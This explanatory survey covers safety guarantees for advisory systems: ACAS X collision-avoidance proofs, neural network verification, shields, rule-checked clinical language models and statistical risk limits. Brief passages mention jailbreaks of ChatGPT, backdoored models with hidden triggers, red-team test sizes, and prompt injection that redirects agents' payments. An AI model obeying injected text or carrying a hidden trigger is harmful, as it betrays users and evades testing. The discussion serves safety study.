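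Many counterexamples would not end in a collision, because ACAS X can issue a new advisory every second and would often strengthen or reverse its first one in time. The comparison left out these later advisories and required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. It also left out the extra scores that ACAS X calculates in flight, and it used the worst case for the pilot's movements before complying. The researchers acknowledge that their safe regions may be too cautious, particularly for "clear of conflict".

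Their 2016 paper relaxes the requirement. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe on its own or if a later advisory can still make it safe. This suits ACAS X, which often starts with a mild instruction such as "do not climb" and issues a stronger one only if the danger grows.

All these figures describe run 13, a version still in development in 2015, so they don't show how later versions behave. The designers also used the counterexamples as test cases for simulations. At the time, the two teams were discussing whether to build the safe regions into ACAS X, either by changing the scores or by checking each advisory before the pilot received it.

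### When the other aircraft manoeuvres

The assumption that the intruder flies straight is hard to accept, because the other pilot may also see the danger and react. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) dropped this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two players who decide independently. The intruder isn't trying to cause a collision, but a strategy that avoids one whatever the intruder does will also work if its pilot is confused.

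In one of their models, the intruder can accelerate up or down any number of times, but its acceleration never exceeds a fixed limit. ACAS X tracks the intruder's position and speed but not its acceleration, so the pilot cannot wait for the intruder to accelerate before responding. The winning strategy is to accelerate at the minimum rate the advisory requires plus the intruder's maximum. Even in the worst case, the gap then grows as fast as it would if the intruder flew straight. The pilot's aircraft must be capable of this acceleration, and the researchers note that no strategy can guarantee escape from an intruder that is strictly more manoeuvrable.

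The advised vertical speed must also be measured relative to the intruder. In the worked example, suppose the intruder starts to climb too, accelerating at an eighth of gravity. A pilot who reacts instantly, accelerates at a quarter of gravity and then holds 1,500 feet a minute gets at most about 39 feet above the intruder before the gap starts to shrink. To be safe, the pilot must accelerate at three eighths of gravity and keep accelerating for as long as the intruder might.

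In another model, the intruder can change the horizontal closing speed up to a limit, but it can't turn round and chase the other aircraft. The safe region then has to work for every closing speed up to that limit.

Jeannin and colleagues proved that every compliant pilot avoids the intruder, provided the intruder flies straight. Cleaveland and colleagues let the intruder manoeuvre within limits and proved that the pilot always has some way to avoid it. Their result covers far more encounters, but it does not guarantee that a pilot who does the minimum to comply will be safe, and somebody would still have to tell the pilot which manoeuvre to fly.

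Cleaveland and colleagues also argue against requiring advice to be safe forever, because the system would then have to give strong advisories early and often. These could distract pilots and lead them to ignore the warnings altogether. They therefore proved versions of their results for safeable advice too.

### Replacing the table with a neural network

A table with billions of combinations takes up a lot of memory, which is a problem especially on certified aircraft hardware. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) describes how its designers shrank the original tables, which would have needed hundreds of gigabytes. They thinned the tables out to 2 gigabytes, then trained 45 small neural networks to imitate them, which reduced the total to 5 megabytes. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees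 for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) describes a similar thousandfold saving, with about the same performance in simulation.

A network calculates an answer for any combination of inputs, including ones nobody tried during training. The drawback is that it has no list of entries to check one by one.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a tool that could prove simple facts about these networks, such as that a network does not raise an alert when the intruder is distant and much slower. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, and each unit outputs zero or its input, whichever is larger. Many current verifiers calculate upper and lower limits for each output across a whole range of situations at once. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the range, or considers the "zero" and "not zero" cases of a unit separately, and tries again. It stops when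 it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

Proving something about a single answer from a network does not prove that a whole flight is safe, because each turn changes the situation the network sees a second later. A series of individually reasonable answers may end badly, so engineers have to analyse the network together with the motion of the aircraft. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) did this in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* for networks inspired by ACAS X. They proved the networks safe when the aircraft's movements stayed within set limits, but looser limits could lead to unsafe encounters.

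In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) reuse the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues. The earlier theorem already covers the motion of the aircraft, so they only have to prove that the network always picks an advisory whose safe region contains the intruder. The resulting guarantee has no time limit.

They applied this method to eight networks that give vertical advice, one for each previous advisory, assuming the intruder was in level flight. The two networks for pilots whose last advice was "do not climb" or "do not descend" were proved safe, in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, each with between 5,259 and 49,428 separate regions of counterexamples. In one case, a pilot who was already following an instruction to climb received advice to descend, which led to a near mid-air collision six seconds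 later. The two safe networks also had counterexamples when the intruder was climbing or descending.

Ordinary testing can easily miss such failures. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues trained a very small network to play a simplified collision avoidance game. They divided the game into 23.2 million cells and identified 185,000 critical ones, where the next action decides whether the aircraft can still escape. They could prove the network safe in only 21,400 of the critical cells, about 12%, and more than 90% of the rest contained a counterexample. But when they sampled encounters at random, only 9.9% reached a critical cell.

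Sheikhi and Bak simulated a million encounters between aircraft at the same height, with random speeds, distances and headings. When the intruder flew straight and responses to the advice were immediate, about eight encounters ended in a collision. When the intruder kept turning, the number rose to between roughly 400 and 600 in a million. They judged that the tools available in 2023 could not fully prove ACAS Xu safe.

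Another approach keeps the table as the standard. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid design for ACAS Xu that divides all possible situations into boxes matching the table's grid. For each box, a verifier checks whether the network's possible advisories are consistent with the table's. This protects against errors in the compression, but a network that passed every check would still repeat any bad advice in the table.

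### What verifiers can handle in 2025 and 2026

Checking facts about single answers from the ACAS Xu networks is now a routine test for verification tools. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competing tools had 116 seconds for each of the 186 standard checks.

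The field has also grown. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. A year later there were eleven teams and 30 sets, with 3,618 checks in total. A new format for specifications lets engineers state constraints that compare two networks, or two answers from the same network. For example, they could require that a collision warning's advice never becomes weaker as the intruder gets closer.

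Proving something about every situation a network could meet is much harder than proving something about small changes to particular photographs. The checks on the largest network in the 2026 competition, which has 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers), are of the easier kind, so comparing its size with the roughly 13,000 parameters of an ACAS Xu network is misleading. The largest networks for which Teuber and colleagues proved something about every situation had 270 units.

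Some cases remain difficult to verify, even for small changes to images. In one test on image classifiers, the tool that later won the 2026 competition failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each. The competition also includes transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but their designers cut them down to two or three layers to make verification feasible.

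A bug in a verifier could produce a false guarantee. In the competition, a wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10. Some of the problems have known answers or hidden counterexamples, to catch tools that report false proofs. One entrant, SobolBox, reports that a constraint holds if it finds no violation among sampled inputs, and its developer describes such results as unsound. An AI coding assistant did most of the work on vibecheck, the second-place tool, over two months, which makes independent checks more useful.

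Some verifiers can produce a proof of their result that a separate, simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) is about making these proofs shorter. Its tests covered ACAS Xu and the three other problem sets from the competition that its verifier could handle at a reasonable speed.

Many verifiers also prove results for exact numbers, but computers round numbers. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions allowed for rounding by slightly relaxing the constraints, so one tool could prove a constraint, another could report a violation, and the judges could count both as correct. The 2026 rules removed that contradiction, but results very close to a limit can still depend on the software that runs the network.

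For advice in ordinary language, proofs cover only a small part of the system. One set of problems in the competition includes a classifier trained on a dataset about harmful medical advice. A separate program first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in a box of values that contains several rewordings of the sentence. The proof does not cover rewordings outside the box or show that the original answer was right. The developers of these problems suggest using such classifiers as filters for larger language systems, which would leave the larger system unproved.

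## Blocking unsafe recommendations before the user sees them

If ACAS X checked each advisory against its safe region before the pilot received it, that check would be a shield. A shield checks each recommendation while the system is running, so nobody has to prove anything about how the system produces them. That makes shields attractive for neural networks and language models, which are hard to verify directly.

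### Finding the actions to allow

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes how to build a shield. An engineer first models the situation as a set of states, with the actions available in each state and the states that each action can lead to. The model needs only the features relevant to safety. The engineer then states the safety constraint, and software computes which actions are compatible with it.

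The software has to check further ahead than the next state. A car doing 100 kilometres an hour one metre from a wall hasn't crashed yet, but no action can prevent the crash. The software therefore starts with every state that meets the constraint and deletes any state in which every available action could lead outside the set. These deletions may leave other states without an acceptable action, so it repeats the process until no more states need deleting. The remaining states form the largest set from which safety can be kept indefinitely. In each of them, the shield allows only actions that cannot lead outside the set.

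*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) calls this set the winning region because it is calculated by treating the situation as a game against an opponent who decides what happens after each action. The thesis proves that if the shield knows the exact state, blocking only the actions that could leave the winning region is the least it can interfere while ensuring safety, because blocking any less would let the opponent force a violation.

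This result covers bans, but Cano Córdoba shows that such a minimal shield may not exist for a duty with no deadline. Suppose the system must recommend treatment at least once, at any time. To guarantee this, a shield must force the recommendation at some point, and it would then overrule a system that would have recommended treatment one step later. If the duty has a deadline, the shield can wait until the last permitted moment to intervene.

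### A drug that must stay in range

In an invented example, the level of a drug in a patient's blood must stay between 4 and 10. Half the drug is gone by the next dose, so the next level is half the present level plus the dose. The system can recommend a dose of 0, 2 or 4.

From any level in the range, a dose of 2 leads to a level between 4 and 7. The software therefore deletes nothing, and the winning region is the whole range. The table gives the next level for a patient now at 6.

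| Recommended dose | Patient takes it once | Patient takes it twice | Patient skips it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 11 | 3 |

If the patient always does as advised, the shield blocks a dose of 0 and allows 2 or 4. If the patient might forget and take the same dose twice, the shield must also block 4, because the level could reach 11. A dose of 2 is still safe.

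If the patient might skip a dose, no recommendation is safe, because the level could fall to 3 whatever the system advises. A higher starting level only postpones the problem. In the first round, the software deletes every level below 8, because a skipped dose would halve it to less than 4. In the second round, it empties the winning region by deleting the remaining levels, 8 to 10, because a skipped dose would halve them to between 4 and 5, which it has already deleted.

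Assuming that the patient never skips two doses in a row doesn't help much. If a patient's level starts at 10, skipping one dose lowers it to 5. Taking the largest dose next raises it to 6.5, and skipping the following one lowers it to 3.25.

The guarantee therefore needs an assumption about the user, just as the ACAS X theorem assumed that pilots comply within five seconds. A hospital could make the assumption true by having a nurse give every dose. For a patient at home, the guarantee would need evidence about how often people skip this drug, or a treatment that tolerates a missed dose. Pranger and Könighofer let an engineer list the actions other people might take and model those people as opponents who may choose any of them. This gives a worst-case guarantee, but only for the listed actions, so the engineer still has to decide whether to include skipping a dose.

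The shield also needs an assumption about measurement error. A dose of 0 is safe when the level is 8 or higher. If the blood test can be wrong by 1, a reading of 8 might mean a level of 7, so the shield should block a dose of 0 unless the reading is at least 9.

### Filtering the options or correcting the choice

A shield can act before or after the system chooses. A pre-shield gives the system a list of allowed actions, and the system picks the one it scores highest. At level 6, the list would include doses of 2 and 4 but not 0. A post-shield lets the system choose any action, then shows the user that choice if it is safe and replaces it if it is not.

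A pre-shield usually gives better advice, because the system can weigh the remaining options, but it works only if the options can be listed and the system can be restricted to them. A post-shield can be attached to almost any system, but its designer has to decide what replaces a blocked choice. Pranger and Könighofer suggest a fixed safe action such as braking, the action with the lowest risk, or the safe action that the system scored highest.

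When no action passes the check, the pre-shield allows the least unsafe actions. That is reasonable for a robot, which has to do something, but the shield may then approve an action that breaks the stated limit. A maker who promises that a system will never recommend an unsafe action can't use this fallback without changing the promise.

An advisory system can also show no recommendation and call a person. But for the patient at level 6, this may have the same effect as the blocked dose of 0, so the fallback is safe only if somebody answers before the next dose is due.

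### When small risks are allowed

The shields described so far rule out any action that could lead to harm, however unlikely the harm. In medicine that would often rule out every action, so a designer may prefer to accept a small risk.

Suppose the patient at level 6 skips 1% of doses at random, and a shield that looks one dose ahead allows any recommendation with a risk of 1% or less. It will approve every dose of 2 or 4. But these doses can never raise a level below 8 back to 8, so the first skipped dose will take the patient below 4. The chance of getting through 100 doses without skipping any is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of harm is about 63%. To keep the total risk at 1% over 100 independent doses, the limit for each dose would have to be about 0.01%.

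Looking further ahead does not solve the problem if each check ignores the risks already taken. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their shield has this weakness, which they accept to keep the calculation manageable.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) give a three-stage example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. The last stage carries an unavoidable 10% risk of harm, and each of the first two offers a choice between a safe action and one with a 10% risk. With an overall limit of 20%, a system can take one of the optional risks, for a total of 19%, but not both, which would make 27.1%. The shield therefore has to record what happened at the first stage to determine whether the second risk is acceptable.

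Heck and colleagues also prove that even with a perfect record, a shield can't always be safe and also leave every safe system alone. Suppose a coin toss sends the system left or right, each side has a safe action and a fatal one, and the overall limit is a 50% chance of death. A system that picks the fatal action on only one side meets the limit, but one that picks it on both sides always kills. If the system picks the fatal action on the left, the record doesn't show what it would have done on the right, so the shield must either block a system that meets the limit or risk passing one that doesn't. They construct an example like this for every limit above 0% and below 100%, so only a limit of zero lets a shield meet both goals.

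The new shields keep the total risk below the limit but allow less freedom of choice. A shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then goes through a log of the system's proposed choices and adds them to the permitted list one at a time. After each addition, software recalculates the highest total risk that any permitted behaviour could produce and keeps the addition only if that risk is within the limit. Over time, the list approaches a point where nothing more can be added safely. The order matters because adding a useless choice early can leave too little room under the limit for a better one.

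Engineers can build the list in advance ("offline") or update it between runs ("online"). Updating it during a run would break the guarantee.

The table compares three kinds of shield on simulated tasks. In the corridor task the system crosses slippery ground near a pit, in the power task it serves requests before a battery runs out, and in the drone task it makes deliveries without crashing. Each system was trained to do its task and ignore safety. The per-step shield blocks any choice whose risk exceeds that of the safest option by more than a set amount.

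| Task and overall limit | Risk with no shield | Zero-risk shield: choices allowed | Per-step shield: risk; choices allowed | New offline shield: risk; choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 10% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 0%; 2.0% | 10.0%; 20.2% |
| Corridor, 20% | 12.5% | 2.0% | 12.5%; 73.5% | 12.5%; 96.8% |
| Power, 1% | 47.9% | 77.1% | 47.9%; about 100% | 1.0%; 79.2% |
| Drone, 5% | 24.0% | 20.7% | 0.1%; 21.1% | 5.0%; 25.9% |

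In the power task, the per-step shield allowed nearly every choice, and the risk was almost 48 times the limit. The new shield kept the risk within the limit in every row and allowed more choices than the zero-risk shield, but the gain was sometimes small. In the corridor with a 10% limit, it still blocked about four in five choices. With a 20% limit, the system was already safe without a shield, but the new shield still blocked 3% of its choices offline and 6% online, each of which would be a good recommendation withheld from a doctor using such a system.

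These results also require the engineer to know every probability in the model. Brorholt and colleagues instead estimate the probabilities from data and keep a range for each. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. More data narrows the range, but a very cautious shield may block the actions that would have provided the data. Brorholt and colleagues get their data from a simulator, but no simulator of sepsis is good enough for this. They also assume that the engineer already knows which outcomes are possible.

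### Checking advice written in prose

Unlike a dosing tool, which has a short list of options, a language model can write anything, so a designer usually has to check its advice after it is generated and before the user sees it.

CORE-Acu, a system that recommends acupuncture treatment, does this in a loop. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-Acu*, built it around a knowledge graph, a database of items and the relations between them. Theirs has 4,628 items and encodes more than 1,200 prohibitions from classical texts and modern guidelines. The loop works as follows:

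1. Software extracts the patient's conditions, such as pregnancy, from the query.
2. The language model writes a treatment plan in a fixed format that lists each needle point by its standard code.
3. Software extracts the points and looks for two kinds of conflict in the graph: two points that must not be combined, or a point prohibited for one of the patient's conditions.
4. If it finds none, the user sees the plan. Otherwise it tells the model exactly what the conflict was and asks for a revision that leaves the other points unchanged.
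5. After five failed tries, it withholds the plan and asks for human confirmation.

The researchers tested the system on 1,000 cases kept out of training. The original language model broke the graph's rules in 30% of cases. Training on acupuncture records reduced this to 4%, and adding the loop reduced it to zero, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.37%. The checker caught 40 violations in first drafts, and the model repaired all of them within five tries. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model without the loop, broke the rules in 8.5% of cases.

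Unless the software had a bug, the released plans were certain to show zero conflicts, because the loop releases a plan only when the checker finds none, and the researchers scored the released plans with the same rules. The 40 successful repairs are more informative, because the system could have reached zero by withholding those plans, but it never had to withhold one.

*Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints* (Fan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes VerClin, which instead applies rules before the language model writes its answer. Software compares the patient's case with a catalogue of guidelines, and other language models acting as specialists discard those that don't seem to apply. The final model receives the rest with an instruction to include them. Fan and colleagues point out that there is no output checker or retry loop to make sure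 it does, and they don't claim a verified safety guarantee.

This approach helps most with omissions, which a ban can't prevent. In the paper's invented example, a man of 52 has chest tightness, reassuring test results, a sore calf and a recent 13-hour flight. A model that goes by the most likely diagnosis might send him home. VerClin is meant to match his case to the guidelines on heart attacks and blood clots and put them near the top of the model's instructions, because missing either condition could kill him. On one benchmark of questions from clinicians, VerClin scored 74.4, compared with 69.9 for a model that looked up five relevant guidelines. Its developers took the guidelines from benchmark material and corrected the rules using failures on the same benchmarks, so they describe the results as fitted performance. The scores measure answer quality and don't count violations.

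### Where the checking can fail

The checker in CORE-Acu checks only what the software extracts from the model's output. Extraction from free prose would be very difficult, since "use this point" and "avoid this point" both contain the point's name. The fixed format avoids most of this difficulty, but the model can still write the wrong name. The Chinese names of Taixi and Taiyuan, two acupuncture points with different uses, differ by one character. If the model confuses them, the checker will examine the wrong point.

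An unsafe recommendation can get through when the query leaves out facts about the patient. If a pregnant patient's query doesn't mention her pregnancy, the software has no condition to compare with the graph and won't block a point prohibited in pregnancy. VerClin at least labels each statement about a patient as supported, contradicted, both or unknown, so it doesn't treat a missing fact as a "no".

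How a system should treat missing information depends on the purpose of the rule. VerClin still applies a guideline that fits the case when nobody knows whether one of its exceptions holds. This is sensible for raising a possible blood clot, where a needless mention does little harm. A ban on a drug in pregnancy should instead block the drug until somebody has asked whether the patient is pregnant. This is the same worst-case reasoning as in the drug example, and it has the same drawback because most patient records leave out a lot.

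The rules have gaps as well. Xu and colleagues estimate that their graph covers about 90% of routine clinical pathways. They made sure it covered every item in the test cases, so the test couldn't show what happens outside it. As they describe the algorithm, a point that isn't in the graph would pass because it has no prohibited relations. The graph also marks points where deep needling is risky, but the loop doesn't use these marks and the plan format has no field for depth, so a plan that names only permitted points could still lead to an injury.

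Blocking gives the narrowest kind of guarantee, that the system never recommends anything on a list of unsafe actions. CORE-Acu has no model of what happens to the patient after acupuncture, so it can't compute a winning region or show that following its advice is safe.

### The case for proving more

Some researchers want proofs to cover far more than a list. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose requiring developers of high-risk AI systems to provide a quantitative safety guarantee with three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that harm never happens or a limit on its probability.

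A shield is a small version of this. In the drug example, the world model is the rule that the drug halves, plus the list of things the patient might do. The specification is the range from 4 to 10, and the verifier is the software that deletes levels.

They mainly argue that testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A hostile developer could even build a model with a hidden trigger, and testers would have no practical way of finding the trigger. Testing is also reliable only if the future resembles the past. A million miles without an accident is good evidence about a self-driving car only while other drivers behave as they did during the test. They may drive more aggressively once they learn that the car always gives way. Similarly, users of an advisory system may stop checking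 its advice if it has always been right.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theory has helped reduce the rate to less than 0.4% a decade.

Under the proposal, the world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more possibilities than can really occur. A proof that covers all of these possibilities also covers what actually happens.

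### The sceptics' reply

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather list the specific dangers and deal with them directly. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to collect data accurate enough to apply them.

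Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the proposal, replied to *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* in its comments. He argued that the laws of physics behind everyday life are completely known, that engineers already have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits, and that they can design new systems to be verifiable instead of having to verify existing ones. He was mainly interested in protecting infrastructure such as software, cryptography and computer hardware.

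Other commenters accepted that a program can be proved to meet its specification, but doubted that anyone could prove it harmless to everything else. One asked how to specify that a program will never, through a series of ordinary requests, trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database, and expected biology to be far worse. Another pointed out that knowing the basic laws of physics isn't enough to predict how water freezes under pressure. In practice, scientists also rely on measurements and on approximations that work only for particular problems.

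The person who receives the advice is the hardest thing to model. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a model of human psychology that is sure to include everything a person might do. A model could meet that requirement by allowing any behaviour, but in the drug example, no recommendation is provably safe once the model allows the patient to skip doses. A useful model therefore has to rule out some behaviour, and only evidence about real people can justify doing so.

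The sceptics have the better argument about general advice, because nobody has a world model that covers what may happen when a stranger acts on advice about their health, money or marriage. Omohundro's point about design is strong for narrower systems. A maker can restrict a tool to one drug, have a pump or a nurse deliver it, and measure the level before every dose, so the model can be wrong in far fewer ways.

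### What AI-written proofs change

Omohundro also predicted that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce, and that prediction has held up well so far. *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) used language models to prove safety and stability for systems that change over time according to known equations. One way to prove safety is with a barrier certificate, a formula that is zero or more at every starting point, is negative in every unsafe state, and never drops from zero or above to below zero as the system changes. For the drug, (level − 4) × (10 − level) would work, because it is negative outside the safe range and a dose of 2 never takes it from zero or above to below zero.

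Finding such a formula for a complicated system used to need an expert or a lot of computing. In LLM2Cert, a language model suggests one, and software lists the conditions it must meet and looks for counterexamples. Automatic solvers try to prove the conditions, and any they can't settle go to another language model. That model writes a proof in Lean, a language for mathematics in which a small trusted program checks every step. If the proof fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. It can't alter the statement it has to prove, and a separate check rejects proofs with missing steps or added assumptions. The system verified 81 of 105 problems, including 22 that the solvers alone couldn't settle.

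A language model can write the proof without being trusted, because a wrong proof fails the check. This removes much of the cost that has kept formal proofs out of ordinary products and makes it easier to redo a proof when a product changes.

The language model received the equations, the unsafe states and the limits on what the system can do at the start. If the equation for the drug is wrong for patients with kidney disease, an AI-written proof about it will be correct but won't help them. AI can also suggest better equations, but somebody still has to test them against measurements from patients, including those who forget their tablets.

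## Statistical guarantees and what a test record can show

Most kinds of advice have no reliable mathematical model, so nobody can prove them safe. A developer can still test the system on many cases and count the unsafe recommendations. If future cases resemble the tested ones, the developer can use that count to calculate a statistical upper limit on how often the system will give unsafe advice.

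### What a clean record proves

Suppose a dosing tool gives no unsafe advice in 1,000 independent test cases. It may be flawless, or it may fail occasionally and have been lucky. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean record over *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who warned that seeing no harm doesn't show that the risk is zero.

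For 1,000 clean cases, the limit is 0.3%. Xu and colleagues reported 0.37% for CORE-Acu, which matches a slightly wider, two-sided interval. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the maker needs about 30,000 clean cases. The table uses figures from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), an audit of eight sets of safety tests for language models. One widely used set has 520 prompts, and the largest has 2,100.

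| True failure rate | Clean cases needed to rule it out | Chance of passing 520 cases anyway | Chance of passing 2,100 cases anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% | 81.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% | 97.9% |

Existing tests are therefore good evidence about common failures and almost no evidence about rare ones.

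These figures assume that the cases are independent. Test writers often produce many rewordings of one question, and a system that handles one rewording will probably handle the others. The usual correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of rewordings per question and *r* is the correlation between their results. With 25 rewordings and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 cases count as only about 8,800 independent cases, and the limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,900.

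Trying several versions on the same data also weakens the evidence, because one of them may pass by luck. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 5% normally takes 59 clean cases. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, divides the permitted 5% chance of error by 315 to account for all its comparisons, which raises the requirement to 171 cases. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) explains that the same correction applies to the fields of a document, and it applies to any recommendation with several parts that could each be wrong. If a prescription has a drug, a dose and a frequency, and the maker wants 95% confidence in the limits on all three error rates at once, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.1.

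Makers also have to count harmful outputs per response, because responses are what users receive. Kaur's example is the published safety report for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Testers collected five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a harmful response. The rate per response can't be calculated from those numbers, because each of the four prompts may have produced more than one harmful response.

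### Conformal risk control

The rule of three applies to a system with a clean record. Many systems sometimes produce unsafe advice, but their makers can withhold the recommendations that look doubtful. Conformal risk control is a method for deciding how much to withhold, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*. It needs four things:

- **A score** for each recommendation, which is higher when the recommendation looks safer. Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Variability*, score a language model's answer by how closely it agrees with other answers to the same question. A bad score doesn't break the guarantee, but the system will have to withhold more.
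- **A cut-off.** The system shows recommendations that score at or above it and withholds the rest.
- **A loss** for each case. Here it is 1 if the system shows an unsafe recommendation and 0 otherwise. The largest possible loss, *B*, is therefore 1.
- **Calibration data**, which are *n* cases that the maker kept out of training, each with a score and a reliable verdict on whether the recommendation was safe.

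The observed risk is the average loss over the calibration cases at a given cut-off. The maker picks the lowest cut-off that satisfies this rule:

*n*/(*n* + 1) × observed risk + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ limit

If the system would show *k* unsafe recommendations in 999 calibration cases, the observed risk is *k*/999 and the left side becomes (*k* + 1)/1,000. This is within a 1% limit when *k* is 9 or less. In the invented results below, the maker would choose a cut-off of 0.8.

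| Cut-off | Unsafe recommendations shown | Left side of the rule | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 | 2.5% | No |
| 0.7 | 13 | 1.4% | No |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1.0% | Yes |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.4% | Yes |

The extra 1 stands for the next patient, who brings the 999 cases to 1,000. If she comes from the same source as the others, she is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so a cut-off that lets through at most 10 unsafe recommendations among them gives her at most a 1% chance of receiving one. The maker doesn't yet know her result, so the rule counts her as one of the 10, which is the worst case. This can only make the cut-off stricter, and a stricter cut-off never adds unsafe recommendations.

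The 1% is a share of all cases, including those where the system withheld its advice. If the system advises on only 200 of 1,000 patients, ten unsafe recommendations would be 5% of the advice that doctors see. A maker might prefer to limit that share directly, but the proof needs a loss that never rises as the cut-off tightens. This share can rise, because the system may withhold safe advice faster than unsafe advice. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the true risk can be almost as high as *B* when the condition is not met. One repair is to replace each case's loss with the worst loss it would have at that cut-off or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with an alternative.

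Errors of omission raise the same difficulty. The method can limit omissions alone by making the system show more. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to limit the share of each gut polyp that software missed in medical images. But a loss that counts both harmful and missing advice may fall and then rise as the system withholds more. A system that withholds all advice still incurs a loss for what it omits, as the do-nothing adviser did in the NOHARM benchmark, so even the strictest cut-off may not meet a 1% limit.

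### Why no sample certifies "never"

Conformal risk control cannot guarantee a limit of zero, because *B*/(*n* + 1) is above zero for any finite number of cases. The smallest limit that *n* cases can support is 1/(*n* + 1), and only if the system gives no unsafe advice in any of them. With 999 cases, that limit is 0.1%. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 9,999 cases. The rule of three requires 30,000 because it gives 95% confidence, while conformal risk control guarantees the limit only on average.

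If no cut-off satisfies the rule, the method falls back to the strictest setting, where the system gives no advice. Without a proof or a shield, only this setting guarantees zero unsafe recommendations. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which presents a method for steering language models away from unsafe text, likewise claims no worst-case guarantee, because its safety data is finite and the range of possible outputs is enormous.

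### Whom the average protects

The guarantee is an average over both the next case and the calibration data, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. A maker calibrates only once, and an unlucky set of 999 cases can give a cut-off that is too loose. In the example, if no two scores tie and the limit forces the system to withhold something, the true rate will be above 1% about 46% of the time. In the polyp test, with a limit of 10%, the missed share averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data. The standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits must have ended above 10%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, a maker with 999 cases should allow 4 unsafe recommendations instead of 9.

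An average over all patients can hide a much higher rate of unsafe advice in a small group. If a group makes up a share *s* of all cases, an overall limit of 1% allows a rate of up to 1%/*s* within the group. If 2% of patients are pregnant, the system could give unsafe advice to half of them and still meet the limit.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in software agents that send emails and make payments. An attacker hides text in an email or web page to change where the money or message goes. The fields that set the destination were about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit on the overall error rate could allow roughly 8% of destination fields to be wrong. In one test with a 10% limit, the overall error rate was 2.9%, but the system let through every destination field under attack.

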